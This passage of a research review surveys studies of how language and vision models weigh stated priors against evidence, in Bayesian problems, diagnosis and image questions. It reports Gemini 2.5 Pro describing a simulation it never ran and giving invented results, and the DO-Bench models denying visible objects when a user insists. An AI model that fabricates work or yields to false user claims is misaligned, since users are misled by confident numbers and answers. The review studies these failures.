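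*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) used this method with German texts, asking models whether a human or an AI had written each one. The prompt stated that AI had written either 20% or 80% of the texts in the study. Changing the stated share from 20% to 80% should raise the log odds of "AI" by 2.77 for every text. Laubrock calculated the actual rise from the probabilities of the two possible one-word answers, so the models could not write out any reasoning steps first.

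Six open base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters moved by only 6% to 51% of the correct amount (prior weights of 0.06 to 0.51). After the further training that turns base models into assistants, five of the six moved too far, with prior weights of 1.3 to 3.9. The sixth, OLMo 3 Think, still moved too little, with a prior weight of 0.44.

The order of the words also mattered. Laubrock tested three of the models with a second version of the sentence, which named the human share before the AI share:

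| Model | Prior weight before assistant training, human share first | After, human share first | After, AI share first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 2.0 | 3.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.49 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.44 |

Both versions contain the same information, yet reversing them nearly doubled Gemma 3 4B's prior weight. A prior weight of 3.8 is a large error. With that weight, a model with no other preference would give a text containing no evidence either way a 0.5% probability of AI authorship when the stated share was 20%, and a 99.5% probability when it was 80%.

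A model can have a high prior weight without favouring the prior over the evidence. If assistant training tripled every log odds, for example, it would triple both the prior weight and the evidence weight, and dividing the logits by three would correct both. Laubrock found that assistant training also made the log odds vary much more from text to text. Relative to this variation, the effect of the stated share grew in five of the six models with the first wording, but in only one of three with the second. The models were overconfident in general, and whether they also gave the prior too much weight relative to the evidence depended on the model and the wording.

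Much of this would not have been visible from the models' chosen answers alone. In a third of the comparisons, the model gave the same answer to nearly every text at both stated shares. An experimenter who could see only "human" or "AI" might conclude that such a model had ignored the base rate.

### Prior weights close to 1

The models in Laubrock's experiment had to answer in one word and estimate the strength of the evidence themselves. The results differ greatly when the prompt states the test's accuracy and the model can calculate before answering.

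Early chatbots had trouble even with these problems. *Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence* (2023) reports that Google's Bard, given a mammography problem in March 2023, answered with the disease's base rate, 10%. In the terms of the regression, its prior weight was 1 and its evidence weight was 0, the reverse of base-rate neglect.

Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tested much newer models on 40 problems, made by combining 20 short scenarios with two tests of different accuracy. Each problem came with base rates of 1%, 10% and 30%, while the test's accuracy stayed the same. One of the tests detected 90% of cases with a 10% false-positive rate, which gives a likelihood ratio of 9. For this test, a model would give the following answers after a positive result if it weighed the evidence correctly:

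| Base rate | Prior weight 1 (correct) | Prior weight 0.5 | Prior weight 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 47% | 90% |
| 10% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| 30% | 79% | 85% | 90% |

The differences are largest when the base rate is low, so a study that used only base rates near 30% could easily miss severe base-rate neglect.

Jhang tested GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and gpt-oss-120b at medium reasoning settings, Gemini 3.8 Flash at low and high settings, and the small open model Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode off. Every model's average prior weight was between 1.000 and 1.002. In a pilot with similar problems, every answer was within one percentage point of the correct one, so the models must also have weighed the evidence correctly. Presenting the numbers as natural frequencies made no difference, because the answers already had almost no error.

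A model with its reasoning mode turned off can still reason in its answer if the answer can be long. This may be why Qwen3-8B did so well with the mode off, since the prompt only required the probability to be on the last line, which left room for a calculation above it.

Jhang also asked the models for five estimates with weights and averaged them. This lowered Claude Sonnet 5.5's prior weight by 0.06 and raised its average error by about one percentage point. Qwen3-8B's error rose by 0.6 points. Averaging is supposed to cancel out individual errors, but these problems have exact answers and the first calculation was already right.

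### When the model has no room to calculate

In a follow-up experiment, Jhang put the base rate and the test's accuracy into short stories and asked for a single estimate. The models had their reasoning modes off, except for gpt-oss-120b, which used low reasoning effort. They had to answer on five different scales, such as 0 to 13 or 0 to 100, and Jhang converted every answer to a percentage:

| Model | Reasoning | Average error |
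|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | On (low) | 0.07 points |
| Gemma 4 26B | Off | 11.1 points |
| GPT-4o mini | Off | 15.7 points |
| Nemotron 3.5 120B | Off | 24.1 points |
| Qwen3-8B | Off | 26.3 points |

Qwen3-8B's average error was even larger on the ordinary scale from 0 to 100, at 37 points, so the unusual scales do not explain these errors. The same model had solved the earlier problems almost perfectly. The two experiments differ in wording and in the space they allowed for working, and Jhang accessed the model through different software, so comparing them cannot show how much each difference contributed.

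Many of Qwen3-8B's wrong answers were numbers copied from the story. Across the single estimates and the other prompt formats, 14 of its 32 answers on the 0 to 100 scale matched the base rate, the detection rate or the false-positive rate. Copying each of these numbers is a different mistake, as it was for the gynaecologists who answered 1% and 90%. Jhang did not report how often each number appeared, so we can't calculate a prior weight for these problems from the results.

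In a later experiment, Jhang tested the effect of written arithmetic more directly by giving four models (Qwen3-8B, Gemma 4 26B, Nemotron 3.5 120B and Spark-X2.6) a new set of problems and comparing several ways of asking for the answer. The models' average error was 5.05 percentage points when they were asked for a direct estimate, 0.76 points when they were asked to write out the arithmetic, and 10.51 points when they were asked for five weighted estimates.

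The steps have to include the calculation, because a model can fill in a line labelled "evidence" without working out how strong the evidence is. In the story experiment, Jhang also tried a template with one line for the prior, one for the effect of the evidence and one for the final estimate. This reduced Nemotron's average error from 24.1 to 16.7 points, but the other three models without reasoning did worse than when they gave a single estimate. GPT-4o mini's error rose from 15.7 to 25.4 points.

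The wording of a problem also limits what a benchmark can measure. *Reasoning over Uncertain Text by Generative Large Language Models* introduced BLInD, a set of text problems with explicitly stated probabilities. *QUITE* (2024) points out that BLInD fills fixed sentence templates with made-up events, and instead offers problems with more varied and natural wording. Doing well on templates shows that a model can calculate from numbers in familiar places, but natural text also requires it to work out which percentage is the base rate and which describes the test.

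### A stated prior over eight classes

A medical test has two possible results and a disease is either present or absent, so one multiplication gives the posterior odds. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tests models on a much longer calculation. In its benchmark, ProteinWorld, a model must identify a protein by running experiments on it. A program generates the proteins, their attributes and the experiments for each world, so the model cannot have learned the answers during training.

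Each world has eight classes of protein, each with its own distribution for eight attributes, and six possible experiments. The prompt contains a prior probability for every class, all the distributions, and the results so far. The model then gives a posterior for the eight classes and chooses the next experiment. Filbry and colleagues generated five worlds and made each class the correct answer once per world, giving 40 runs of up to six experiments each.

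In the simple version, the experiments reveal the exact values of attributes. Filbry and colleagues give an example with four classes and equal priors, in which the first measurement is −1.47. For Xylocorein, the measured attribute has a mean of −0.78 and a variance of 0.43, so the bell-curve formula gives the measurement a probability density of 0.354. For Nebulase, with a mean of 0.94 and a variance of 0.81, the density is 0.012. The other two classes have densities close to zero. The measurement therefore favours Xylocorein over Nebulase by about 29 to 1, which gives posterior probabilities of 96.7% and 3.3%.

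With its reasoning mode off, Gemma 4 31B gave 64.3% and 35.7%. It correctly ordered these two classes and ruled out the other two, but its odds were only 1.8 to 1. Because the priors were equal, the prior weight has no effect. If the model had no preference for either class name, its answer implies an evidence weight of about 0.17. With reasoning on, it worked through the four densities and gave the exact posterior.

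An uneven prior would add one step, multiplying by the prior odds. If the prompt had stated that Nebulase was ten times as common as Xylocorein, the correct odds would have been 29 to 10 in favor of Xylocorein, or a probability of 74%. Most of the calculation is in finding the likelihoods, and a model that gets those wrong will give a wrong posterior even if it uses the prior correctly.

Filbry and colleagues tested five models without reasoning: Qwen 2.5 32B, Phi-4, Gemma 4 31B, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 35B. All five moved far from the exact posterior after only a few experiments. The newer models often identified the most likely protein but gave it too much or too little probability, while the weaker ones did no better than guessing.

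These errors also made the models worse at finding the answer. Filbry and colleagues compared each model with an exact Bayesian program that chose its own experiments. By the end, every model without reasoning gave the correct class an average probability more than 30 percentage points below the program's. In this task, a wrong posterior worsens both the model's answer and its choice of the next experiment.

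The two Gemma models and Qwen 3.6 also have reasoning modes. With reasoning on, their error was close to zero after any number of experiments, and Gemma 4 31B was as successful as the exact program throughout. The remaining mistakes were arithmetic errors and answers that ran out of space before the final division. The models set up Bayes' rule correctly but used far more computation than they needed, often rechecking a correct posterior for thousands of tokens.

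This is strong evidence that reasoning models can carry out the full calculation, but weaker evidence about how they use priors. Filbry and colleagues measured the total error rather than the prior weight, and all their worked examples use equal priors, which cancel. Jhang's experiment varied the base rate, so it tests the use of the prior more directly, though on easier problems.

Reasoning also helped in a game of 20 Questions, where the models had to guess an animal. Filbry and colleagues got the likelihoods from each model itself by asking how likely a "yes" was for each animal and question. They then calculated the posterior these answers implied and compared it with the probabilities the model gave directly. The two soon disagreed without reasoning, but Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions when it reasoned.

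### Problems that require code

The hard version of ProteinWorld has no exact formula for the likelihood, because attributes depend on one another nonlinearly and the experiments return noisy results that depend on several attributes. To find the probability of a result for one class, a solver has to average over all the attribute values a protein of that class could have. Solvers usually estimate this average with a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws many random proteins from each class and averages how well they fit the results.

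Filbry and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, this version of the task. In an example with four classes, equal priors and two experimental results, it gave these posteriors:

| Class | Reference simulation | Reasoning only | Reasoning, told not to simulate | Reasoning and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 36.0% | 10.2% | 54.6% | 37.2% |
| Glycorectin | 21.6% | 0.8% | 45.4% | 21.4% |
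| Luminase | 16.2% | 4.3% | 0% | 14.8% |
| Somatoplexin | 26.1% | 84.7% | 0% | 26.6% |

With reasoning only, Gemini correctly proposed a Monte Carlo simulation because the problem had no exact formula. It could not run one, but it described the sampling as if it had and reported made-up results. It gave 85% to a class whose correct probability was 26%. A user who read only the explanation would see a correct method followed by precise numbers. Gemma 4 31B recognised that it could not run code and used rough approximations instead.

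When instructed not to simulate, Gemini stopped inventing results but oversimplified the problem. It reasoned from the average attribute values of each class and did not account for how much individual proteins vary. As a result, it completely ruled out Luminase and Somatoplexin, although there was a 42% chance that one of them was correct.

On average, these answers are closer to the reference than the invented ones, with a typical error of 21 percentage points instead of 29. They are still worse for a series of experiments, because if a model uses this posterior as its next prior, the two classes start at zero and no later result can raise them above zero. In the same way, a species missing from a whitelist cannot be identified from any photograph. Filbry and colleagues chose an error measure that penalises such zeros heavily. On this measure, where 0 is a perfect match, the answers with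 zeros score about 4.9 and the invented ones about 1.1.

With access to Python, Gemini wrote a correct simulation with a million random samples per class and came within about 1.5 percentage points of the reference for every class. Across all runs, its error and its gap to the exact program both fell almost to zero. It had already described the method correctly without Python, so the improvement came from being able to run the calculation.

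Code had already helped much older models with easier problems. *Reasoning over Uncertain Text by Generative Large Language Models* (2024) had models translate each problem into a formal version, such as Python arithmetic or a probabilistic logic program. This improved results significantly on BLInD and on an adapted version of CLADDER, a benchmark with more natural-sounding contexts. With this method, the model only has to copy the base rate into the right place, and the program gives it a weight of exactly 1. If the model enters the wrong number, the program will still calculate a precise answer, but it will be wrong for the original problem.

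### Consistency within and across conversations

A model's probabilities can also contradict one another. If a model gives an event a 50% chance and its opposite a 55% chance, no single prior or posterior can contain both numbers. Filbry and colleagues checked for such contradictions with 30 sets of forecasting questions, ten for each of three rules:

- The probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 1.
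- A stricter condition cannot be more probable than a looser one that includes it.
- Two descriptions of the same event must get the same probability.

They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 2.5 32B, the last of which has no reasoning mode. When they asked each question in a separate conversation, almost every combination of model and rule had a violation rate above 50%. Gemini, for example, gave a 60% chance that Russia would control at least 70% of the Donbas on a certain date, but an 80% chance that it would control at least 75%. It also gave a 3% chance of at least 1,000 deaths in a conflict between India and Pakistan, but a 10% chance of a four-figure death toll.

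When the questions came one after another in the same conversation, the violation rates fell sharply for all three models. Gemini broke a rule in 10% of the sets, and Gemma in one of the 30. When its earlier answers are in the context, a model can subtract its probability for an event from 1 to get the probability of the opposite. Consistency within a conversation therefore does not mean that the first answer was accurate.

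The high violation rates across conversations may also overstate the problem. Filbry and colleagues counted any difference, however small, as a violation, and they used a setting that adds some randomness to each answer, so asking an identical question twice could produce two different numbers. They did not report a repeated-question test, which would show how much of the inconsistency comes from wording and how much from chance.

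A user can avoid part of this problem by stating the base rate in the same prompt as the evidence. If the user asks the model for a probability in one conversation and uses it as the prior in another, the second conversation should include the number. Otherwise the model may start from a different prior, even though its weights have not changed.

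## Priors described in words, in medicine and with images

A doctor who asks a language model about a patient rarely supplies the numbers that Bayes' rule needs. The prompt may mention that the patient came to a village clinic, and the model has to estimate from this a base rate for each possible disease, as well as how strongly the symptoms point to each one. Even without exact numbers, experimenters can change only the description of the setting and see which way the answer moves.

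### The same cases as a quiz and as primary care

Fukushima, Kurokawa and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of prior probability information on large language model performance*, tried this with 322 cases from "Diagnosis Please", a specialist quiz in the journal *Radiology*. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, each patient's history and the published captions of the scans, but not the scans themselves. The model named the most likely diagnosis and two alternatives.

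One prompt did not mention where the cases came from. Another told the model that this was a quiz, in which rare diseases, newly described diseases and unusual forms of common diseases are more likely than typical cases. The last told the model that it was a primary care physician seeing a patient in its clinic.

| Description in the prompt | Correct diagnosis among the three | Correct diagnosis named first |
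|---|---|---|
| None | 64.9% | 57.8% |
| Quiz | 70.2% | 60.2% |
| Primary care | 59.9% | 52.8% |

Both descriptions moved the answers in the expected direction. The quiz description helped mainly by adding rare diseases to the list, and its 2.4-point gain in correct first choices could easily be due to chance. One patient had SAPHO syndrome, a rare inflammatory disease of the bones, joints and skin. Claude ranked it third without a description and first with the quiz description, and left it out with the primary care description. The effect was uneven, though, and in a case of a rare breast tumour the quiz description moved the correct answer from first place to second.

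Claude could have reasoned well and still scored lower in the primary care version. Rare diseases are less common in a clinic, so a model that believed the description should have favoured common ones. That would lower its score because the description was false for these cases.

The experiment can't show whether the answers moved by the right amount. If SAPHO syndrome is the answer in 1 of 1,000 similar clinic cases and in 1 of 10 similar quiz cases, the prior odds rise from 1:999 to 1:9, so the model should multiply its odds for the disease by 111. But a disease could rise from third place to first in the ranking whether the model multiplied its odds by 5 or by 500. All the cases also came from the quiz, so a model that gave rare diseases far too much weight could still have scored well, since it had no ordinary patients to misdiagnose.

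The prompts also differed in more than the prior. The quiz version told the model that its goal was to answer correctly, and the primary care version gave it a different role. Fukushima and colleagues note that Claude's training data may have included some of these published cases, and the word "quiz" might have helped it recall them.

*A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) suggests grading both the size and direction of a model's revisions to its diagnoses when new findings arrive. Raters score these revisions from 1 to 5, and the top score requires them to be in proportion to the strength of the evidence, without base-rate neglect or double counting. The rubric does not require numerical probabilities, so raters must judge for themselves whether a revision is proportionate. Even doctors can judge this badly, as most of Gigerenzer's gynaecologists did in the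 mammogram problem.

### Where the patient lives

A place name can also provide a prior, as a photograph's location does for a species classifier. Asiedu, Tomasev and colleagues (2024), in *Contextual Evaluation of Large Language Models for Classifying Tropical and Infectious Diseases*, tested Google's Gemini Ultra on 52 invented patients. It named the right disease for 46.8% of them from symptoms alone, and for 61.5% when the prompt added the patient's location, risk factors, age and gender. The results were slightly better when the prompt kept location and risk factors but left out age and gender.

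The researchers then moved the patients to San Francisco, where these diseases are less likely. Accuracy fell in every version of the prompt that included a location, but it fell least when the prompt also gave all the symptoms and risk factors. Bayes' rule predicts this pattern, because a new prior is less likely to change the top diagnosis when the other evidence is strong. As in the primary care experiment, a model that used the new prior correctly should have scored lower, because the researchers moved the patients but still counted the original diagnoses as correct.

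In *Does Country Matter?*, Munira and Kabir (2026) used real patients from a district of Bangladesh. They gave two small open models, Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B, nine facts about each person, such as age group, diabetes and anaemia. The models had to answer in a single token whether the person had chronic kidney disease. Both models were right about 156 people, 65 of whom had the disease. Munira and Kabir then asked about these 156 again, replacing only the country with each of 25 others.

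Qwen3 still detected all 65 patients when the prompt placed them in India, Spain or the United States. It detected 57 in France, 51 in Afghanistan and 50 in Norway or Iceland. Mistral's results hardly changed, except that it wrongly diagnosed 20 of the 91 people without the disease when the prompt placed them in the United Arab Emirates.

Qwen3 made fewer diagnoses for Norway, where kidney disease is less common, but also for Tonga, Mauritius and the Maldives, where it is relatively common. The country names affected the answers, but not consistently in line with the countries' actual base rates.

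The design could detect only some changes. Because the researchers kept only people whom both models had classified correctly, a country that raised a model's prior could not increase the number of patients the model found, only the number of false alarms. The yes-or-no answers also hide any shift too small to change a decision, which may be why a small group of borderline patients accounted for most of the changes.

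Even a model with accurate figures for each country's prevalence should not apply the full difference between countries here. Countries differ in kidney disease partly because their people differ in age and diabetes, and the prompt already stated both. Applying the full difference would count those causes twice.

A language model has priors even when the prompt doesn't describe any. *MoBayes* (2026) divides 49 diseases into common, medium and rare, and finds that an unaided language model does much worse on the rare ones. It attributes this to the model giving too much probability to diseases that medical text mentions more often. This is plausible, but a doctor who used base rates perfectly would also do worse on rare diseases than on common ones.

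A model can also do worse on rare cases because they are harder. Dinc, Bardak and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative analysis of large language models in clinical diagnosis*, gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet patients' histories and basic test results. It diagnosed all the common cases correctly but only 55.9% of the complex ones, many of which involved rare conditions. They did not vary the prior, so the difference in accuracy is not evidence of how the model used one.

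### When text outweighs an X-ray

Vision-language models take images as well as text, so a written description can compete directly with what a picture shows. *MC-CXR* (2026) tests ten such models on chest X-rays. It starts from questions that a model answers correctly from the image alone, then adds misleading text:

| Misleading text | Correct answers that changed | Changed answers that matched the text |
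|---|---|---|
| Preliminary note on the image | 78.1% | 85.3% |
| Report from an earlier scan | 60.9% | 64.7% |
| Reason for the scan | 45.6% | 64.2% |

Misleading images also changed some answers, but only 17.6% of those changes were to the diagnosis the extra image suggested, compared with 74.6% for text. The models had to answer directly, so these results may not hold for models that reason first.

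The reason for the scan is the closest of the three to a prior. Patients whose doctors suspect pneumonia have it more often than other patients, so a model should take the suspicion into account. A preliminary note instead gives another reader's opinion of the same image. It also deserves some weight, depending on how often such notes are right. A model that trusted them could do well in a hospital with reliable notes but badly on a test where every note is misleading.

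Irrelevant text is easier to judge, because a medical history unrelated to the question has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should have no effect. In *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026) found that irrelevant reports heavily influenced the models they tested, and that the text dominated decisions even when the X-ray contained the evidence.

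Giving a prior too much weight can do as much damage as ignoring it. Suppose that 1% of patients have a disease. The table compares a very clear X-ray, which favours the disease by 1,000 to 1, with the positive mammogram from the first section, which favours it by 10 to 1:

| Prior weight | After the clear X-ray | After the positive mammogram |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (prior ignored) | 99.9% | 91% |
| 1 (correct) | 91% | 9.2% |
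| 2 (prior counted twice) | 9.3% | 0.1% |

Ignoring the prior does the most harm with the mammogram. With the clear X-ray, it adds only nine points, but counting the prior twice makes the model miss a disease that is almost certainly there. A developer who treats every error as base-rate neglect and tells the model to rely more on the prior would make this double-counting worse.

### A user who contradicts the picture

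*DO-Bench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how easily a user's statement can change a model's report of what is in an image. It used 124 scenes, most generated by an image model. Each scene contains one object that seems out of place, and the researchers removed another that normally belongs there. The models had to answer whether each object was in the picture.

The researchers asked whether an object was in the picture, first without any comment and then after a statement that contradicted the picture. For visible objects, the statement was one such as "I suspect there is no" followed by the object's name, and stronger versions replaced "suspect" with "believe" or "am certain". For absent objects, the statement claimed the object was there. As the user expressed more certainty, many open models denied the presence of visible objects more often, and several reported absent objects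 more often.

The researchers also asked about the visible objects using cropped images. Without any comment from the user, most models denied fewer of the objects when the images were cropped. The researchers then tested four sizes of the open model InternVL2.5 with every combination of crop and user statement. Closer crops reduced denials at each level of certainty, and stronger statements increased them for each crop. The two effects were roughly independent, much as the prior and the evidence are separate terms in the log-odds form of Bayes' rule. But the researchers counted wrong answers and did not measure probabilities, so they could not tell whether either effect was the right size.

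The first score below summarises errors over all four levels of certainty, for both visible and missing objects, with 100 meaning no errors. The second score is the percentage of visible objects the model recognised in cropped images without any comment from the user.

| Model | Resistance to the user's statements | Objects recognised in crops |
|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP 7B | 8 | 89 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 22 | 68 |
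| InternVL2.5 8B | 66 | 85 |
| InternVL2.5 78B | 64 | 88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 81 | 89 |
| GPT-5.2 | 85 | 88 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (thinking) | 91 | 93 |

The closed models in the last three rows were much harder to mislead than the open ones. Size alone did not explain this, since the largest InternVL2.5 did no better than the 8B version. Poor vision also lowers the first score, because that score includes errors made when the user had not said anything. The second score covers only objects that are present, so a model that always answered "yes" would get 100.

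*DO-Bench* uses "prior" to mean a user's claim about one picture. Under Bayes' rule, this claim would be testimony, weighted by the user's reliability. If users who say they are certain are right nine times out of ten, their claim that an object is absent might count for 9 to 1 against it. If the picture favours the object by 1,000 to 1, and the object was otherwise as likely to be there as not, the combined odds are about 111 to 1 in its favour. A model that denies an object it can see clearly therefore gives the user's claim far too much weight.

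### Guessing from the question

The wording of a question can suggest its answer. A model could answer "yellow" to "What colour is the banana?" without using the image. Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, tried to measure this by asking different questions about the same 540 images. They started with questions from existing benchmarks and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write four new ones for each image, including one written from the image alone so that its wording would contain few clues.

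All eleven models did worse on the new questions, and worst on those written from the image alone. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 74.3% on the original questions to 35.9% on these, and the small open model Phi-4 Multimodal fell from 49.8% to 10.0%. Singla and colleagues attribute the drop to the models' reliance on wording and memorised knowledge.

However, the new image-only questions were also harder. A Claude model rated their difficulty at 4.1 out of 5, compared with 2.5 for the originals. Human reviewers corrected 43% of the answers Gemini wrote for the image-only questions.

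In their most direct test of guessing, the researchers withheld the images from six open models. Accuracy on the original questions fell from 40–69% to 5–9%, so nearly all the correct answers had depended on the image. Some of the wrong answers may still have been guesses that overrode what the image showed, but this test cannot identify them.

Adding examples to the prompt raised accuracy on three of the new question types by 8 to 18.5 points when the type of example matched the way Gemini had written the question. The examples were other questions about the same image with their correct answers, so part of the gain probably came from the extra information they gave about the image's contents.

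### Three-legged peacocks

A clearer test uses pictures that contradict a known expectation. If a model is shown a peacock with three legs and answers that it has two, it has probably relied on what it learned about peacocks in training. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for this in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*. Some of its pictures match the usual expectation, while others show animals with the wrong number of legs or the wrong colours, traffic signs with the wrong shapes, or objects in unusual positions.

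They then put 16 solved examples before each question, using other pictures from the same task. The changes in accuracy for two sizes of the open model Qwen3-VL were:

| Model | Pictures that break the expectation | Ordinary pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 32B | +15.1 points | −1.6 points |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | +27.2 points | +2.9 points |

The larger gain on the unusual pictures suggests that the models could often extract the right answer from the image, but their prior expectations overrode it. If the examples had only taught the answer format, results should have improved on both kinds of picture. Models of about the same size from five families also improved on the whole set, by 9.7 to 30.3 points.

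The examples may have done this partly by changing the prior. The researchers balanced them between ordinary and altered pictures where they could, so a model could learn from the prompt that strange animals were common in this collection. A Bayesian reader would then rely less on the usual number of legs, even if it saw the pictures no better than before. The results for counting fit this account. Accuracy on altered animals rose by about 30 points in both models, but accuracy on ordinary animals fell by 6 to 7 points. Using examples taken only from ordinary pictures would help to show whether the models used the image better or just expected more altered animals. The researchers also looked inside the models for changes in how they use the parts of an image that support or contradict the expectation.

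The examples did not reliably help when a model couldn't do the visual task. When the models had to count 8 to 16 simple shapes, with no animal to suggest a number, examples raised accuracy for some numbers and lowered it for others. Correcting how much weight a model gives its prior does not provide the evidence it fails to extract from the image.

### Base rates about people

Some base rates describe groups of people, and using them can cause offence even when it is accurate. In 2019 Cao, Kleiman-Weiner and Banaji found that people used such base rates themselves and then criticised others for doing so. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) repeated the experiments with GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

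In the first problem, a man and a woman work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. GPT-4o typically gave a 73% chance that the man was the doctor, and Claude 67%. The models were then told that one of the two had performed surgery, and they estimated again. They also estimated what share of doctors and what share of nurses perform surgery. Their updated answers were mostly close to the results of applying Bayes' rule to their own estimates.

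In a later experiment, the models solved a similar problem about a pilot and a flight attendant. After some unrelated questions in the same conversation, they read about a man and a woman who had both performed surgery. A "Person X" claimed that the man was more likely to be a doctor. The models rated this claim from 1 to 7 for intelligence, accuracy, fairness and justness, with 4 as neutral. People in the 2019 study gave median ratings between 3 and 4. GPT-4o's median was 2 on every scale, and Claude's was 1.

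Vitali and Banaji call this hypocrisy, because the models had just used base rates in their own answers. But a low accuracy rating is more consistent with the models' other estimates than it seems. In at least 99% of trials of the hospital problem, the models estimated that no nurses perform surgery. If so, anyone who has performed surgery must be the doctor, whatever the base rate.

Suppose instead that half of doctors and 5% of nurses perform surgery, and that there is a 70% chance that the man is the doctor. A doctor is then 10 times as likely as a nurse to perform surgery. If the man operated, there is a 96% chance that he is the doctor, and if the woman operated, there is an 81% chance that she is. If no nurses perform surgery, both probabilities are 100%, and Person X is wrong to distinguish between the man and the woman.

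This doesn't explain why the models also rated the claim as so unfair. They may have interpreted Person X as prejudiced, as some people probably did. Vitali and Banaji consider this possibility and answer that, whatever the reason for the ratings, the models had still just made the same kind of judgement that they rated as unfair.

People strongly condemned the claim about doctors, but objected less to similar claims about butchers and firefighters, and did not object significantly to one about construction workers. The same reasoning applies to each job, so something other than accuracy must explain the difference. Cao and colleagues had suspected the status of the profession. The two models condemned the claims about all these jobs.

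A group's base rate improves a prediction only if the facts about the individual leave some doubt and don't already account for the base rate. Its effect should also be no larger than the real difference between the groups. *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (2026) describes models that assigned female sex to patients almost every time in some specialties. Depression and anxiety disorders are about 1.5 to 2 times as common in women, so a patient with one of these disorders has a 60% to 67% chance of being female. Someone who had to name one sex would do best to guess "female" every time, but the models sometimes assigned a sex without being asked, and so stated as fact something that was only moderately likely.

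Personal details can also change a diagnosis without acting as a consistent prior. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested Chinese language models on 19 medical cases. In eight cases, changing the patient's sex significantly altered the rank of the experts' preferred diagnosis, and changing the patient's income did so in five. Sex is a clue to many diseases, and income may be to some. But the changes did not consistently favour any group of patients, so they may reflect unstable answers more than learned base rates.

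Acting on a base rate can be unfair even when the rate is accurate, because of who the mistakes affect. Suppose 70% of a hospital's surgeons are men, and visitors assume that every surgeon they haven't met is a man. They will be right 70% of the time, but every mistake will be about a woman. A woman who is a surgeon there can accept the 70% figure and still object that visitors keep assuming she is a man.

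## Why a stated prior is underused or overused

In Laubrock's experiment with human and AI texts, the same change in the stated base rate had 6% of the correct effect on one model and nearly four times the correct effect on another. Overuse of the base rate therefore needs explaining as well as neglect. Several causes are plausible, but the evidence for them in large language models is uneven.

### What training rewards

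Suppose a network learns to diagnose a disease from a test as accurate as the mammogram, with a likelihood ratio of 10 for a positive result. Every training case comes from a clinic where 10% of patients have the disease, and every training prompt states this. In the regression from the first section, with the evidence weighted correctly, the network's output is:

log posterior odds = a + b × log prior odds + log likelihood ratio

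The log prior odds are −2.197 in every prompt. To fit the training data, the network needs a + b × (−2.197) to equal −2.197. Any prior weight b can achieve this if the constant a makes up the difference. The three networks below therefore fit the training data equally well, but they disagree when a user states a base rate of 1%:

| Prior weight b | Constant a | Positive test, 10% stated | Positive test, 1% stated |
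|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.197 | 53% | 53% |
| 1 | 0 | 53% | 9.2% |
| 3 | 4.394 | 53% | 0.08% |

Training on one population leaves the prior weight b undetermined, so the trained model can overuse a stated prior or neglect it. If the classes are balanced, the log prior odds are zero and b does not affect any training output. The penalty on large weights that developers often use in training would then push b towards zero.

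If the stated number varies but predicts nothing, the only optimal policy is to ignore it. Suppose the prompts state 1% or 50% at random, while 10% of patients have the disease in both cases. After a positive test, the probability of disease is 53% whichever number the prompt contains, so any prior weight b other than zero increases the loss. Training rewards a prior weight of 1 only if base rates differ between populations and the stated numbers match them, as in ACE's simulated problems.

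The preceding result is mathematical, but its extension to language models, whose training text describes many populations, is a conjecture. Because that text also contains people's mistakes, a model that predicted it perfectly would often neglect base rates, as Gigerenzer's gynaecologists did, even if every base rate in the text was accurate.

Too little training may also explain why a prior is underused or overused. *Efficient Probabilistic Inference in Generic Neural Networks Trained with Non-Probabilistic Feedback* (2016) found that the performance of small networks depended on the number of training trials, and suggested that insufficient training may be why animals sometimes fall short of optimal inference. The researchers compared a network with a monkey trained on the same sequence of trials. They chose the network's learning rate to fit the monkey's progress, so similar learning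 curves would be only weak support for this explanation.

### Whether there is a likelihood to multiply

A model that has learned posteriors directly may have no separate likelihood to combine with a new prior. To use the new prior correctly, the model has to separate the evidence from its old prior. Half of the mammogram classifier's training patients had cancer, so its output of 91% should fall to 9.2% under a new prior of 1%. If 91% of those patients had had cancer, the same output would contain no evidence, and the answer should fall to 1%.

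Knowledge from text may also be incomplete. A textbook might state that 90% of patients with a disease have a fever, but the likelihood ratio also depends on how common fever is among people without the disease. Shavit describes a similar gap for a learner who has counted only how often a cue accompanies an outcome.

Researchers can look for a likelihood by asking the model for it. Vitali and Banaji did this for the hospital problem, and the estimates mostly fitted Bayes' rule. But they asked for the likelihoods last in each session, so the models could have produced figures to match the posteriors they had already given. Asking for the likelihoods in a separate conversation would be a stricter test.

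Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, inferred the strength of the evidence from the models' answer probabilities instead. They gave four small open models 2,765 questions, each with a passage and an image that supported different answers. For example, the passage might describe a grey sky while the image showed a blue one. They measured the log odds between the two answers with the question alone, with only the passage, with only the image, and with both. The question alone gives the model's prior. Subtracting it from the log odds with the passage gives the strength of the text evidence, and the same subtraction works for the image. Their equation is:

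log odds with both = prior + text weight × text evidence + image weight × image evidence

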